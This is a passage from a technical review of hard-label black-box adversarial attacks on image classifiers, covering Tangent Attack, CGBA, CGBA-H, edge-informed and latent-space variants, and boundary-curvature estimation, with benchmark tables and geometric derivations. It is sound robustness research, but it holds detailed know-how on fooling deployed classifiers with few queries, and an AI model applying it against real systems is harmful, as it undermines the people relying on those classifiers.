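Ma and colleagues used a ratio of 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They found that varying the ratio made little difference in targeted attacks on ResNet-50.

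### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The main comparison used 1,000 correctly classified images and four undefended networks for each dataset. HopSkipJump and both versions of Tangent Attack used the same number of initial probes and the same stopping threshold for binary search. In targeted attacks, all three started from a random image of the target class. The ImageNet images were 299 by 299 pixels, so the distortions aren't directly comparable with those for 224 by 224 images. The table gives mean distortions on ImageNet.

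| Network and goal | Queries | HopSkipJump | Tangent Attack | Semi-ellipsoid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, targeted | 1,000 | 95.3 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Inception-v3, targeted | 10,000 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| SENet-154, targeted | 1,000 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| SENet-154, targeted | 10,000 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-101, targeted | 1,000 | 63.1 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-101, targeted | 10,000 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
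| Inception-v3, untargeted | 1,000 | 57.3 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 10,000 | 7.97 | 7.79 | 7.76 |
| SENet-154, untargeted | 1,000 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| SENet-154, untargeted | 10,000 | 4.84 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| ResNet-101, untargeted | 1,000 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101, untargeted | 10,000 | 4.02 | 4.11 | 4.02 |

Results on the fourth network, Inception-v4, were close to those on Inception-v3. In targeted attacks, the tangent jump lowered the mean distortion by 8 to 16 percent at 1,000 queries and by about the same percentage at 10,000.

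Tangent Attack builds its lead in queries early. In the targeted attack on Inception-v3, HopSkipJump needed about 1,200 more queries to match the mean distortion Tangent Attack had reached after 1,000. The lead was about 2,000 queries by a budget of 5,000 and didn't grow after that. These leads are approximate because they are interpolated between the published budgets. The results at the start of the attack also fit the flat-boundary calculation. After 300 queries, HopSkipJump's mean distortion was 111.6, almost the same as the 111.8 for the much slower Boundary Attack, while Tangent Attack had reached 103.8.

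The gains in untargeted attacks are smaller, between 2 and 8 percent at 1,000 queries, and they nearly disappear by 10,000. By 5,000 queries on ResNet-101, Tangent Attack has fallen behind HopSkipJump, and it stays behind. Ma and colleagues conclude that the half-ball suits targeted attacks and the semi-ellipsoid suits untargeted ones, which they attribute to the shape of the boundary. But on ImageNet the two versions never differ by more than 2.5 percent in mean distortion, so the choice between them matters little.

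The tangent jump hardly helps on CIFAR-10. In targeted attacks, it lowered the mean distortion by 1 to 3 percent relative to HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries, but by 10,000 queries HopSkipJump had very slightly lower distortion on all four networks. The untargeted results are just as close.

The smaller image space is a likely reason. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so with 100 probes the cosine between the estimated and true normals is about 0.14 instead of 0.02. In the flat-boundary model, HopSkipJump's first jump from 20 times the minimum distortion then no longer overshoots. It reaches about 7.4 times the minimum, while the tangent jump reaches about 8.8 because its radius is smaller.

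Further tests on ResNet-50 suggest that 100 initial probes are too many for targeted attacks on ImageNet. Smaller first batches generally gave lower distortions because they saved queries, although 5 probes did worse than 30. Starting from the target-class image closest to the original also worked better than starting from a random one. Either change could also be made to HopSkipJump.

### Later comparisons

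In Reza and colleagues' independent test on ImageNet, the semi-ellipsoid version of Tangent Attack had a modest advantage over HopSkipJump in targeted attacks and practically none in untargeted ones. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median distortions were 64.3 for HopSkipJump and 63.1 for Tangent Attack at 1,000 queries, 51.5 and 46.6 at 2,500, and 8.0 and 7.9 at 20,000. The area under the curve of median distortion against queries, which measures performance over the whole run, was 4 to 12 percent smaller for Tangent Attack on the four networks they tested. In untargeted attacks, the areas differed by less than 3 percent, and HopSkipJump had the smaller one on three of the four networks.

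Chen Ma, the first author of the Tangent Attack paper, later retested Tangent Attack and HopSkipJump for *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, using eight ImageNet networks, including three vision transformers. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, Tangent Attack had a higher mean distortion than HopSkipJump on six of the eight. Most of the differences were about 3 percent or less, but on one transformer Tangent Attack's mean was 9.1 and HopSkipJump's was 8.0. Tangent Attack again did much better in targeted attacks. On the standard vision transformer, its mean distortion was 52.1 at 1,000 queries, compared with 61.5 for HopSkipJump, and 8.6 at 20,000, compared with 8.9.

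### As an add-on to QEBA

Because the tangent jump needs only a boundary point and an estimated normal, it can replace the jump in other attacks built on HopSkipJump. Ma and colleagues added it to QEBA-S, a version of the attack by Li and colleagues that draws its probes from a smaller space of spatial patterns. The size of the distortions suggests that these attacks were targeted. The table gives the means for Inception-v3.

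| Attack | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 111.6 | 95.3 | 52.5 | 30.4 |
| Tangent Attack | 103.8 | 80.3 | 42.1 | 25.6 |
| QEBA-S | 100.3 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 18.4 |
| QEBA-S with the tangent jump | 104.5 | 75.6 | 33.1 | 17.8 |

Adding the tangent jump to QEBA-S makes it worse at 300 queries but better from 1,000 onwards. At 10,000 queries, the jump reduces distortion by 4.8 units for HopSkipJump but only 0.6 for QEBA-S, while drawing the probes from a smaller space reduces it by 12. An attacker with a large query budget therefore gains much more from a better estimate of the normal than from a better jump, and the jump helps less once the estimate has improved.

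The theorem depends on Euclidean distance. Ma and colleagues also ran the attacks with distortion measured as the largest change to any colour value. Under this measure, a tangent line need not lead to the closest boundary point. They describe the results as similar to HopSkipJump's, which is true for most networks. However, in untargeted attacks on ResNet-101 with 10,000 queries, the largest change averaged 0.044 for Tangent Attack and 0.028 for HopSkipJump.

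## CGBA: the semicircle guided by an estimated normal

Tangent Attack uses an estimated normal to choose its search plane, then stops on SurFree's circle at an angle that depends on its step length. CGBA, which Reza and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same plane but follows the circle until it reaches the boundary. Their variant for targeted attacks, CGBA-H, finishes with a straight-line search and works better on curved boundaries.

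### One iteration

CGBA starts from a boundary point *b*, like the earlier attacks. In iteration *t* it takes these steps:

1. Draw 30√*t* random perturbations, query *b* plus each of them, and combine the answers into an estimated normal *n̂*, as HopSkipJump does.
2. Subtract the part of *n̂* that lies along *u*, the direction from *o* to *b*, and rescale the rest to length 1. This is *v*, the second direction of the search plane. Because *n̂* points into the adversarial region, the attack searches only the side of *v*.
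3. Query the images on the semicircular path at 45, 67.5 and 78.75 degrees, and so on, halving the remaining angle to 90 degrees each time. Stop at the first non-adversarial image.
4. Run a binary search over the angle between *b* and that image until the two ends are within 0.0001 of each other. The last adversarial image becomes the new *b*.

In the running example with an exact normal, the image at 45 degrees is (5, 5). It is adversarial because 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is more than 6. The image at 67.5 degrees is (1.46, 3.54). Its sum is 3.71, which is less than 6, so step 3 ends. The binary search then tries 33.8, 50.6, 59.1 and 54.8 degrees and converges to 53.1 degrees, the best point in the plane, at distance 6.

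The query at 33.8 degrees is redundant on a flat boundary, since 45 degrees has already worked, but the published algorithm restarts from *b*. This wastes little, as the search in this plane takes 19 queries, one more than a single binary search between *b* and *o* would take.

SurFree stops its binary search when the remaining range is 1 percent of the distortion. CGBA needs far more precision because a typical probe in its next step moves at most about 0.0002 towards or away from the boundary. If *b* were much deeper than that inside the adversarial region, nearly every probe would be adversarial and the estimate of the normal would be useless.

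### What the probes add

With 1,000 queries, CGBA searches about ten planes, while SurFree can test 125 to 165 directions, so each of CGBA's planes must contain much more of the true normal.

In the flat-boundary model, a direction adds to 1/*d*² in proportion to its squared component along the normal, which gives a rough way to compare the estimated normal with the probes used to build it. Each probe reveals only the sign of its component, not the size, so the attacker has to weight all probes equally. The resulting direction has a squared component of about 2/π, or 0.64, times the sum of the probes' squared components.

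Thirty probes are thus as useful as about 19 random directions from the same space, each searched perfectly. Including the 19 search queries, CGBA uses about 2.6 queries per equivalent direction, which falls to 1.9 by the tenth iteration, with 95 probes. SurFree uses six to eight queries per direction even when its test angles suit the boundary. But CGBA makes no progress while probing, and its estimate describes the boundary only very close to *b*.

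The estimate is still crude. For ImageNet, Reza and colleagues draw the probes from the 9,408 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients, a sixteenth of the total. If the true normal's projection onto that space has half the normal's length, as in Li and colleagues' figures for QEBA, an estimate from 30 probes has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true normal.

CGBA tolerates this because it uses *n̂* only to choose the plane and the side. On CIFAR-10, Sun measured the angle between *n̂* and the normal within the plane, using 100 further probes confined to the plane as the reference. The error was 48 degrees when CGBA started with 10 probes and 38 degrees with 40. An attack that searched along *n̂* would often go badly wrong with errors this large, but on a flat boundary the arc search still ends at the best point in the plane.

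### Why the arc always meets the boundary

The semicircular path joins *b*, which is adversarial, to *o*, which is not, so the label must change somewhere along it, whatever the shape of the boundary. The binary search will find such a change. Every image on the path is at distance *d* cos θ from *o*, so the new boundary point can't be farther away than *b*.

Even with this guarantee, the search can use about 20 queries and end at *b*, with no improvement, if *v* points the wrong way. It can also settle on a crossing that isn't the closest one, as SurFree can.

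A straight search from *o* along the normal, as in GeoDA, has no such guarantee. Suppose the adversarial region in the running example is a disc of radius 4 that has *b* on its edge and the same normal there. Its centre is at (12.4, 3.2). The ray from *o* along the normal passes 8 units from the centre, so it misses the disc even though the normal is exact. CGBA's arc leaves the disc at 23.4 degrees, giving a new boundary point at distance 9.18 from *o*.

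Reza and colleagues make the same comparison for a parabolic boundary whose closest point is at distance *h* from *o*. They take the extreme case in which the line from *o* to *b* is tangent to the parabola. If this line makes an angle of 45 degrees with the parabola's axis, *b* is 2.83*h* from *o*. The search along the exact normal makes no progress, because it ends at the same distance on the other side of the axis. The arc search ends at 1.12*h*. For narrower parabolas, the search along the normal finds no adversarial image.

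The CGBA paper also compared the arc search with a search along *n̂* in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the same first boundary point and the same estimated normal for both. Both searches improved as more probes went into the estimate, but the arc search was better by a wide margin throughout. This is good evidence for the arc search, but it doesn't test the arc against the jumps in HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack. Like the arc search, those jumps can't miss the adversarial region, because they search back from an image already known to be adversarial.

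### CGBA-H: leave the arc early

In a narrow region, the arc's exit point can be well away from the closest adversarial image. CGBA-H therefore uses the arc only to find an adversarial image in a promising direction. It halves the angle between *u* and *n̂* and queries the image on the arc at the resulting angle. It keeps halving the angle until the queried image is adversarial, then runs a binary search on the straight line from that image to *o*.

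In the flat running example with an exact normal, half of the 53.1-degree angle is 26.6 degrees. The image at that angle is (8, 4), which is adversarial. The straight search ends at a distance of 6.71, compared with 6 for CGBA.

The order reverses when the region is narrow enough. The table gives calculated distances, not measurements on a classifier, for discs of different sizes. All the discs have *b* on the edge and the same exact normal.

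| Adversarial region | Closest point in the plane | Search from *o* along the normal | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat boundary | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.71 |
| disc of radius 20 | 7.20 | 7.67 | 7.28 | 7.34 |
| disc of radius 10 | 7.89 | 10.00 | 8.09 | 7.89 |
| disc of radius 4 | 8.81 | misses | 9.18 | 8.81 |

For the disc of radius 4, the image at 26.6 degrees fails and the one at 13.3 degrees works. The line from the second image to *o* passes almost through the disc's centre, so CGBA-H ends within 0.01 units of the best point.

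How narrow the region is depends on its size relative to the current distortion. A disc of radius 4 seen from a distance of 10 is as narrow as one of radius 40 seen from 100. As the attack gets closer to *o*, the same boundary looks flatter, so CGBA should improve relative to CGBA-H in long attacks. Reza and colleagues explain several of their results this way.

CGBA-H is also closely related to Tangent Attack. Both query an image on the same circle, in the plane of the estimated normal, and then search straight towards *o*, but they start at different angles round the circle. In a large image space, *n̂* is almost perpendicular to *u*, so CGBA-H starts at about 45 degrees in every iteration and then tries 22.5 and 11.3 degrees. Tangent Attack's first angle shrinks as the attack proceeds and reaches 11.5 degrees by the twenty-fifth iteration.

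### Targeted results

Reza and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images per network, with the same random starting image for every method. They left out SurFree, GeoDA and Triangle Attack, which have only untargeted versions. They included the Adaptive History-driven Attack (AHA), which uses the average of its past queries to steer its random perturbations. The table gives the median distortion on ResNet-50.

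| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 51.54 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 63.09 | 46.55 | 31.94 | 16.95 | 7.87 |
| AHA | 56.55 | 37.91 | 23.04 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 78.99 | 63.60 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 36.86 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA is the worst of the five up to 5,000 queries and the second best at 20,000. The starting boundary points had a distortion of about 85, and CGBA's median was 79 after 1,000 queries, so each of its first ten or so iterations cut the distortion by less than 1 percent. An arc that leaves the adversarial region at about 7 degrees gives a reduction of that size. CGBA-H cut the distortion by about 4 percent per iteration with the same number of probes.

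CGBA-H has the lowest median at every budget in the table, and also did on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. However, its early lead over AHA is tiny. Part of its lead over HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack comes from its low-frequency probes rather than its search path, because Reza and colleagues ran those two attacks in the full image space.

The CIFAR-10 experiment removes this difference because every attack searched the full space. On an 18-layer network, the median targeted distortions after 1,000 queries were 1.26 for CGBA-H, 1.66 for Tangent Attack, 1.77 for HopSkipJump and 2.01 for CGBA. CGBA-H therefore has a real early advantage. Part of it may come from its small first batch of 30 probes, since smaller batches also helped Tangent Attack. By 20,000 queries, all four medians were between 0.247 and 0.256.

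CGBA also overtook CGBA-H on CIFAR-10, between 5,000 and 7,500 queries on this network and between 10,000 and 15,000 on a wider one. This fits the idea that the boundary looks flatter from close up. Reza and colleagues add that the region of the target class is probably wider to begin with, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of 1,000.

### How many frequencies to keep

Reza and colleagues varied the number of low-frequency coefficients in an experiment on 100 images. The table gives the resulting distortions.

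| Coefficients kept | CGBA, untargeted, 1,000 queries | CGBA, untargeted, 10,000 | CGBA-H, targeted, 1,000 | CGBA-H, targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 1.19 | 57.85 | 11.17 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 0.96 | 57.41 | 10.07 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 0.88 | 55.32 | 9.57 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 1.05 | 55.62 | 10.08 |
| about 1,000 | 4.81 | 1.41 | 55.54 | 15.94 |

In the untargeted columns, a smaller space speeds up the start of the attack but makes it stall sooner, as expected. Keeping 2,352 coefficients works best at 1,000 queries, and keeping 9,408 works best at 10,000.

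In targeted attacks, the choice makes almost no difference at 1,000 queries. The narrow target region may limit early progress more than the quality of the normal does. SurFree showed no clear trend in the same experiment. With 1,000 queries, its untargeted distortion stayed between 8.4 and 10.4 for all five sizes. The flat-boundary model doesn't explain this, because under that model a smaller space should help random directions too.

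### Trying fifty starting images

A targeted attack usually starts from one randomly chosen picture of the target class. Reza and colleagues instead use *K* pictures. They run a binary search between *o* and the first picture to find a boundary point, and record its distance from *o*. For each further picture, they query one image in its direction from *o*, at the shortest distance found so far. If that image isn't adversarial, they drop the picture. If it is, they run another binary search in that direction and update the shortest distance.

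With *K* = 1, this takes about 20 queries and gives a distortion of about 85. Raising *K* to 50 adds about 110 queries and lowers the distortion by more than 30. Of the 49 further pictures, in random order, only about 3.5 should improve on the best so far, so the attacker needs just 49 single queries and three or four binary searches.

CGBA-H needed 1,000 queries to reach a median of 56 from a random start. Choosing the start from 50 pictures reaches about the same median with 130 queries, so an attacker with a small query budget gains more from this choice than from any change to the search path. Both CGBA and CGBA-H stayed ahead of their random-start versions when Reza and colleagues counted the extra queries. They note that the same procedure would help other attacks. It requires 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class.

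*GuidedRay* gives further evidence that pictures of the target class help, here in attacks that limit the largest change to any colour value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each colour difference between the original and the picture, so the resulting direction may miss the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1 percent of directions from target-class pictures reached the target class, compared with 0.5 percent of those from other pictures. GuidedRay also screens each candidate with one query before any boundary search, and generates varied candidates because similar ones tend to fail together.

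### Using the edges of the starting image

Even a good starting picture is far from *o*, and a targeted attack uses most of its first thousand queries to reduce that distance. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) argue in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* that boundary geometry is poorly suited to this stage. Their Targeted Edge-informed Attack uses the content of the target-class picture instead. Because a classifier takes many of its cues from outlines, the attack keeps the picture's outlines and changes the smooth areas between them.

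The attack finds edges with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. Blurring the result gives a mask *M* with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. The attack then moves the current image *x* towards the original by

*x* + α(*o* − *x*)(1 − *M*),

calculated separately for each pixel. It keeps a running average of the direction and makes each step 10 percent longer than the last until the image loses the target label.

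A second stage works on small patches. The attack picks a random patch where the image still differs strongly from the original and moves it in the same way, fading out the change near the patch's border to avoid creating new edges. It keeps the change if the classifier still assigns the target label. After 25 failures in a row, it switches to CGBA-H. On average, this happened after about 550 to 600 queries.

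The attack needed an average of 251 queries over four networks to cut the distance between the target-class picture and the original by 60 percent, while AHA, the next fastest, needed 845. The table gives the median distortions on ResNet-50 from the same experiment, with 1,000 pairs of images.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 80.7 | 69.0 | 48.7 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
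| CGBA-H | 58.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| AHA | 52.1 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Edge-informed attack, then CGBA-H | 41.1 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The edge-informed start gives a large advantage at 1,000 queries, but the advantage shrinks steadily afterwards. At 20,000 queries on the vision transformer, CGBA-H did slightly worse with this start (a median of 4.96) than without it (4.64).

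The table is also an independent check on CGBA. Its figures for CGBA and CGBA-H are within about 30 percent of those published by Reza and colleagues, and much closer for CGBA-H. But AHA ranks higher than in the original test. It leads CGBA-H up to 10,000 queries on ResNet-50 and the other two convolutional networks, and is still slightly ahead of CGBA at 20,000 queries on ResNet-50. CGBA-H therefore reliably beats AHA only at large query budgets. Swaminathan and Akgün's results for HopSkipJump are less useful, because their median of 79.6 after 20,000 queries is ten times the figure in the CGBA paper, which suggests a fault in how they ran the attack.

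Swaminathan and Akgün started from one picture per pair, and their attack reached a median distortion of 59.7 on ResNet-50 after 200 queries. Reza and colleagues chose among 50 pictures and brought the distortion below about 55 with 130 queries. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different image pairs, but it suggests that an attacker who has many pictures of the target class should try those first. The two methods can be combined by starting the edge-informed attack from the best picture.

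The semicircular search also works when the classifier returns more than a label. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) use it with a normal estimated from class probabilities to replace the classifier's *K* highest-ranked labels instead of just the first.

### The semicircle in a latent space

CGBA uses the same low-frequency space for every image. *Latent Geometric Chords* (Khine and colleagues, May 2026) replaces it with a space that an autoencoder has learned from photographs. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder *E* compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent vector, and the decoder *G* turns a latent vector back into an image.

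The attack encodes the original as *z*ₛ = *E*(*o*) and runs CGBA among latent vectors. It adds random perturbations to the current latent boundary point, estimates a normal from the labels, and searches the semicircular path between that point and *z*ₛ. To test a latent vector *z*, it queries the image

*o* + *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*ₛ),

with colour values clipped to their permitted range. The difference between the two decoded images is the "chord" of the title.

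Autoencoders lose fine detail, so querying *G*(*z*) directly would produce a blurred copy of the original even if the latent vector were unchanged. Taking the difference cancels much of this loss, and when *z* = *z*ₛ the queried image is exactly *o*. When Khine and colleagues removed this step, the adversarial images became blurred and their colours shifted.

When the search runs in latent space, the arc must still cross the boundary, because the decoded path joins an adversarial image to *o* and the decoder is continuous. Each new latent vector is no farther from *z*ₛ than the last, but this doesn't guarantee that the decoded image is no farther from *o*, because the decoder can turn a shorter latent step into a larger change in pixels.

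Khine and colleagues give another reason for using chords. They prove that if latent vectors have *k* components, the set of all chords has dimension at most 2*k*, which they describe as a larger search space than the *k* dimensions of decoded images. But an upper bound doesn't show that the space is larger. *z*ₛ is also fixed throughout an attack on one image, so the available images form a shifted copy of the decoder's output, which has at most *k* dimensions. The attack's benefits more plausibly come from anchoring the changes to the original and from directions that resemble natural image content.

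In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, Khine and colleagues report a mean distortion of 12.8 for their attack and 77.9 for CGBA. Much of this sixfold gap comes from a weak baseline. The table instead uses CGBA-H, the version intended for targeted attacks, and compares median distortions.

| Network | Queries | Latent Geometric Chords | CGBA-H in Khine and colleagues' test | CGBA-H in Reza and colleagues' test |
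|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 64.2 | 74.3 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 11.2 | 50.9 | 9.5 |
| VGG-16 | 1,000 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |
| VGG-16 | 10,000 | 8.8 | 28.7 | 7.8 |
| Vision transformer | 1,000 | 42.3 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| Vision transformer | 10,000 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

On the two convolutional networks, CGBA-H did far worse in the 2026 test than in the original one, and the latent attack doesn't beat the original figures. Swaminathan and Akgün's median of 10.2 on ResNet-50 also supports the original figures. On the vision transformer, the two tests of CGBA-H agree at 10,000 queries. The latent attack reduces the median there by about a third, which is the most credible evidence that it has an advantage in Euclidean distortion.

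The latent attack's advantage in appearance is clearer. Khine and colleagues measure it with the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. On the vision transformer at 10,000 queries, the index averaged 0.988 for the latent attack and 0.896 for CGBA-H in targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, CGBA reached a smaller mean distortion, 1.71 compared with 3.10, but the latent attack had a slightly higher index, 0.996 compared with 0.993. A learned space thus appears to limit how far distortion can fall, as a small set of frequencies does, but the remaining changes disturb the image's structure less.

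Khine and colleagues also built a latent version of CGBA-H. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, CGBA-H is much better than CGBA in pixel space but worse in latent space. On ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, the latent-space median was 11.2 for CGBA, which searches the full arc, and 19.8 for CGBA-H, which finishes in a straight line. One possible reason is that the target region is less narrow in latent coordinates, but they didn't measure this.

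Unlike pixel attacks, this attack requires a trained autoencoder and a run of its decoder for every query. Khine and colleagues used a public autoencoder trained on ImageNet and found that it also worked against classifiers of scenes and faces, so the attacker may not need to train one for each task. The choice of autoencoder still affects distortion. In targeted attacks on the vision transformer with 10,000 queries, mean distortion was 6.3 with an autoencoder based on VGG-16 and 10.9 with one based on ResNet-50.

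A targeted attack also needs a latent vector whose queried image has the target label, but encoding a picture of the target class doesn't always produce one. When it doesn't, Khine and colleagues adjust the vector by gradient descent on a classification loss for up to 50 steps. A hard-label attacker can't compute that gradient from the classifier under attack, so this step requires a substitute model or more access than the setting allows.

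## How curved decision boundaries are, and a search that measures the curvature

CGBA-H does better than CGBA in most targeted attacks, and Reza and colleagues attribute this to a sharply curved boundary around the target class. A hard-label attacker can't observe that curvature directly, but in 2025 Sun extended CGBA's search to estimate it from labels alone, then used the estimate in a new attack, CDBA.

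### Curvature within a slice

The search plane cuts the decision boundary in a curve. The curvature at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there, so a straight line has zero curvature. If the adversarial region in the running example is a disc of radius 10, its edge has a curvature of 0.1. The useful quantity for an attack is the relative curvature, which is the curvature multiplied by the current distortion *d*. It is 1 in the example, because the disc's radius equals the distance from *o* to *b*. The relative curvature falls as the attack approaches *o*, even if the curvature stays the same.

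For the boundary in the full image space, let *F* be the classifier's score for the original class minus its score for the adversarial class, so that *F* = 0 on the boundary. A plane that contains the true normal and a unit vector *t* along the boundary cuts it in a line with curvature

|*t*ᵀ*H t*| / ‖∇*F*‖,

where ∇*F* is the gradient of *F* and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives.

An attacker's search plane rarely contains the boundary's normal, which makes the boundary look more curved than it is, just as a plane that cuts a ball near its edge gives a much smaller circle than one through its centre. If the projection of the unit normal onto the search plane has length *c*, the curvature in that plane is 1/*c* times the value from the formula. On a nearly flat boundary, *c* is about the minimum distortion divided by the lowest distortion in the plane. If the closest adversarial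 image in the plane is 20 times as far from *o* as the closest one overall, the curvature therefore looks about 20 times too large.

The curvature of the loss differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. The loss is the number that training is designed to reduce, and anyone with the network's weights can compute how it curves as the image changes. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, yet its usual loss is curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. Penalising that curvature directly made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. Because these results concern the loss, they are only indirect evidence about the curvature of the boundary.

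### Flat in most directions

The early evidence for flat boundaries was also indirect. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues found that distances to the boundary within random subspaces matched their predictions for low curvature. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature directly for two convolutional networks, at the boundary point closest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curvature was close to zero in the large majority of directions and substantial in only a few.

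The boundary curved along largely the same directions from image to image, and the networks were especially sensitive to changes along them. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from 200 of these directions. The part of an adversarial perturbation inside it had 60 to 64 percent of the perturbation's length, compared with 25 percent for random noise. An average over all directions may therefore understate the curvature that matters to an attacker. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that the apparent curvature also depends heavily on the choice of plane. Near a single image, the boundary looks strongly curved in some slices and flat in another.

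*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) concludes the opposite, that no hyperplane could approximate the boundary. If the boundary were flat, a straight line between two boundary points would stay on it, and the two classes would have equal scores all along the line. But the network's scores varied along such lines. This experiment tests flatness over the whole distance between two points, while Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at single points, so both results can be correct. SurFree needs the boundary to be flat from *b* to the new boundary point, which neither experiment tests directly.

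*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured boundary curvature in two 50-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with adversarial training, at boundary points near 50 test images. In both networks, the boundary was more curved in subspaces built from the directions of nearby adversarial images than in random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the training method affected curvature much more than the network's architecture did.

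Paiton and colleagues also criticise earlier curvature formulas, which they tested on spheres of known curvature. One of them, from Poole and colleagues (2016), had an average error equal to the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions. This flaw is minor, since a single extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce exactly this error. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis did far worse. As printed, it doesn't rescale the gradient to length 1 before using it to remove the component along the normal. The 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues prints the same expression. Their measurements are unreliable if their code made the same mistake, but unaffected if it is only a misprint.

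### Slices from ten attacks

None of these studies compares targeted and untargeted attacks, but Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five attacks of each kind. At the first boundary point of each attack, they estimated the normal with 400 queries. They then turned the search direction step by step from *u* towards *n̂* and located the boundary in each direction. The boundary curves gently in the untargeted plots, but in the targeted ones it curves sharply around a narrow adversarial region.

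Ten slices are too few to show how typical this difference is. The two groups also started from different kinds of image, the untargeted attacks from random noise and the targeted ones from a picture of the target class.

A narrow region may also have corners instead of a smoothly curved edge. A targeted attack must stay within one wrong class, whereas an untargeted attack can move among all of them. The target class also borders other wrong classes, so a slice may contain a corner where two nearly flat pieces of boundary meet. Fitting a circle across that corner would give a high curvature estimate.

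### A path through the nearest points

Sun's method, dynamic curvature estimation, starts after CGBA's arc search has moved from *b* to a new boundary point *b*′. It assumes that the boundary between these two points is part of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, so the attacker needs one more piece of information to choose one circle.

Knowing the direction of the normal at *b* would be enough, but the estimate *n̂* is too inaccurate. In Sun's test on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, using CGBA's usual 30 initial probes, *n̂* was about 40 degrees off within the plane, compared with an average of 45 degrees for a random direction from the correct side of the boundary. The attacker therefore runs a second search, along a path that contains the closest point to *o* on each possible circle.

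To derive the path, set the distance from *o* to *b* to 1 and place *b* at (1, 0). Let γ be the angle at *o* between *b* and *b*′. Any circle through both points has its centre (*x*₀, *y*₀) on the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. This bisector passes through the midpoint of *o* and *b* and runs parallel to the line from *o* to *b*′, so

*y*₀ = tan γ (*x*₀ − ½).

The closest point to *o* on the circle lies on the straight line from *o* to the centre. If that line is at angle θ, then *y*₀ = *x*₀ tan θ, and combining the two equations gives

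*x*₀ = tan γ / [2(tan γ − tan θ)].

Let *r* be the distance from *o* to this closest point. The point is as far from the centre as *b* is, which means

*r*² − 2*r x*₀/cos θ = 1 − 2*x*₀.

Substituting for *x*₀ gives Sun's path:

(tan γ cos θ − sin θ) *r*² − *r* tan γ + sin θ = 0, with θ between 0 and γ.

The smaller solution for *r* is the near side of the circle, and the larger one is the far side. The path starts at *b*′, where θ = γ and the circle has become a straight line, and ends at *o*, where θ = 0. Since *b*′ is adversarial and *o* is not, a binary search over θ finds a boundary point between them. If the boundary really is a circle, this is its closest point to *o*. The same θ also gives the relative curvature:

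κ̂ = 1 / √[(*x*₀ − 1)² + *y*₀²].

In the running example with a disc of radius 10, CGBA's arc leaves the disc at γ = 36.0 degrees, and *b*′ is 8.09 from *o*. The second search begins at half that angle, 18.0 degrees, where the path is 6.42 from *o* and the image is not adversarial. The next query, at 27.0 degrees and distance 7.91, is adversarial. The search converges to the disc's closest point to *o*, at 26.6 degrees and distance 7.89. These angles give *x*₀ = 1.6 and *y*₀ = 0.8. The centre is therefore at (16, 8) in the original units, the radius is 10, and κ̂ = 1.

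A circle through *b* and *b*′ must have a diameter at least as large as the distance between them, so κ̂ can't exceed 2/sin γ. Sun discards estimates above 1,000 as unreliable. An estimate can be that large only if the arc search has turned by less than about 0.11 degrees, which means the attack has hardly moved. If the boundary curves around *o* instead of away from it, the search stops at *b*′ and returns a curvature near zero, so the estimate can't be used to tell this case from a flat boundary.

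### Targeted and untargeted boundaries

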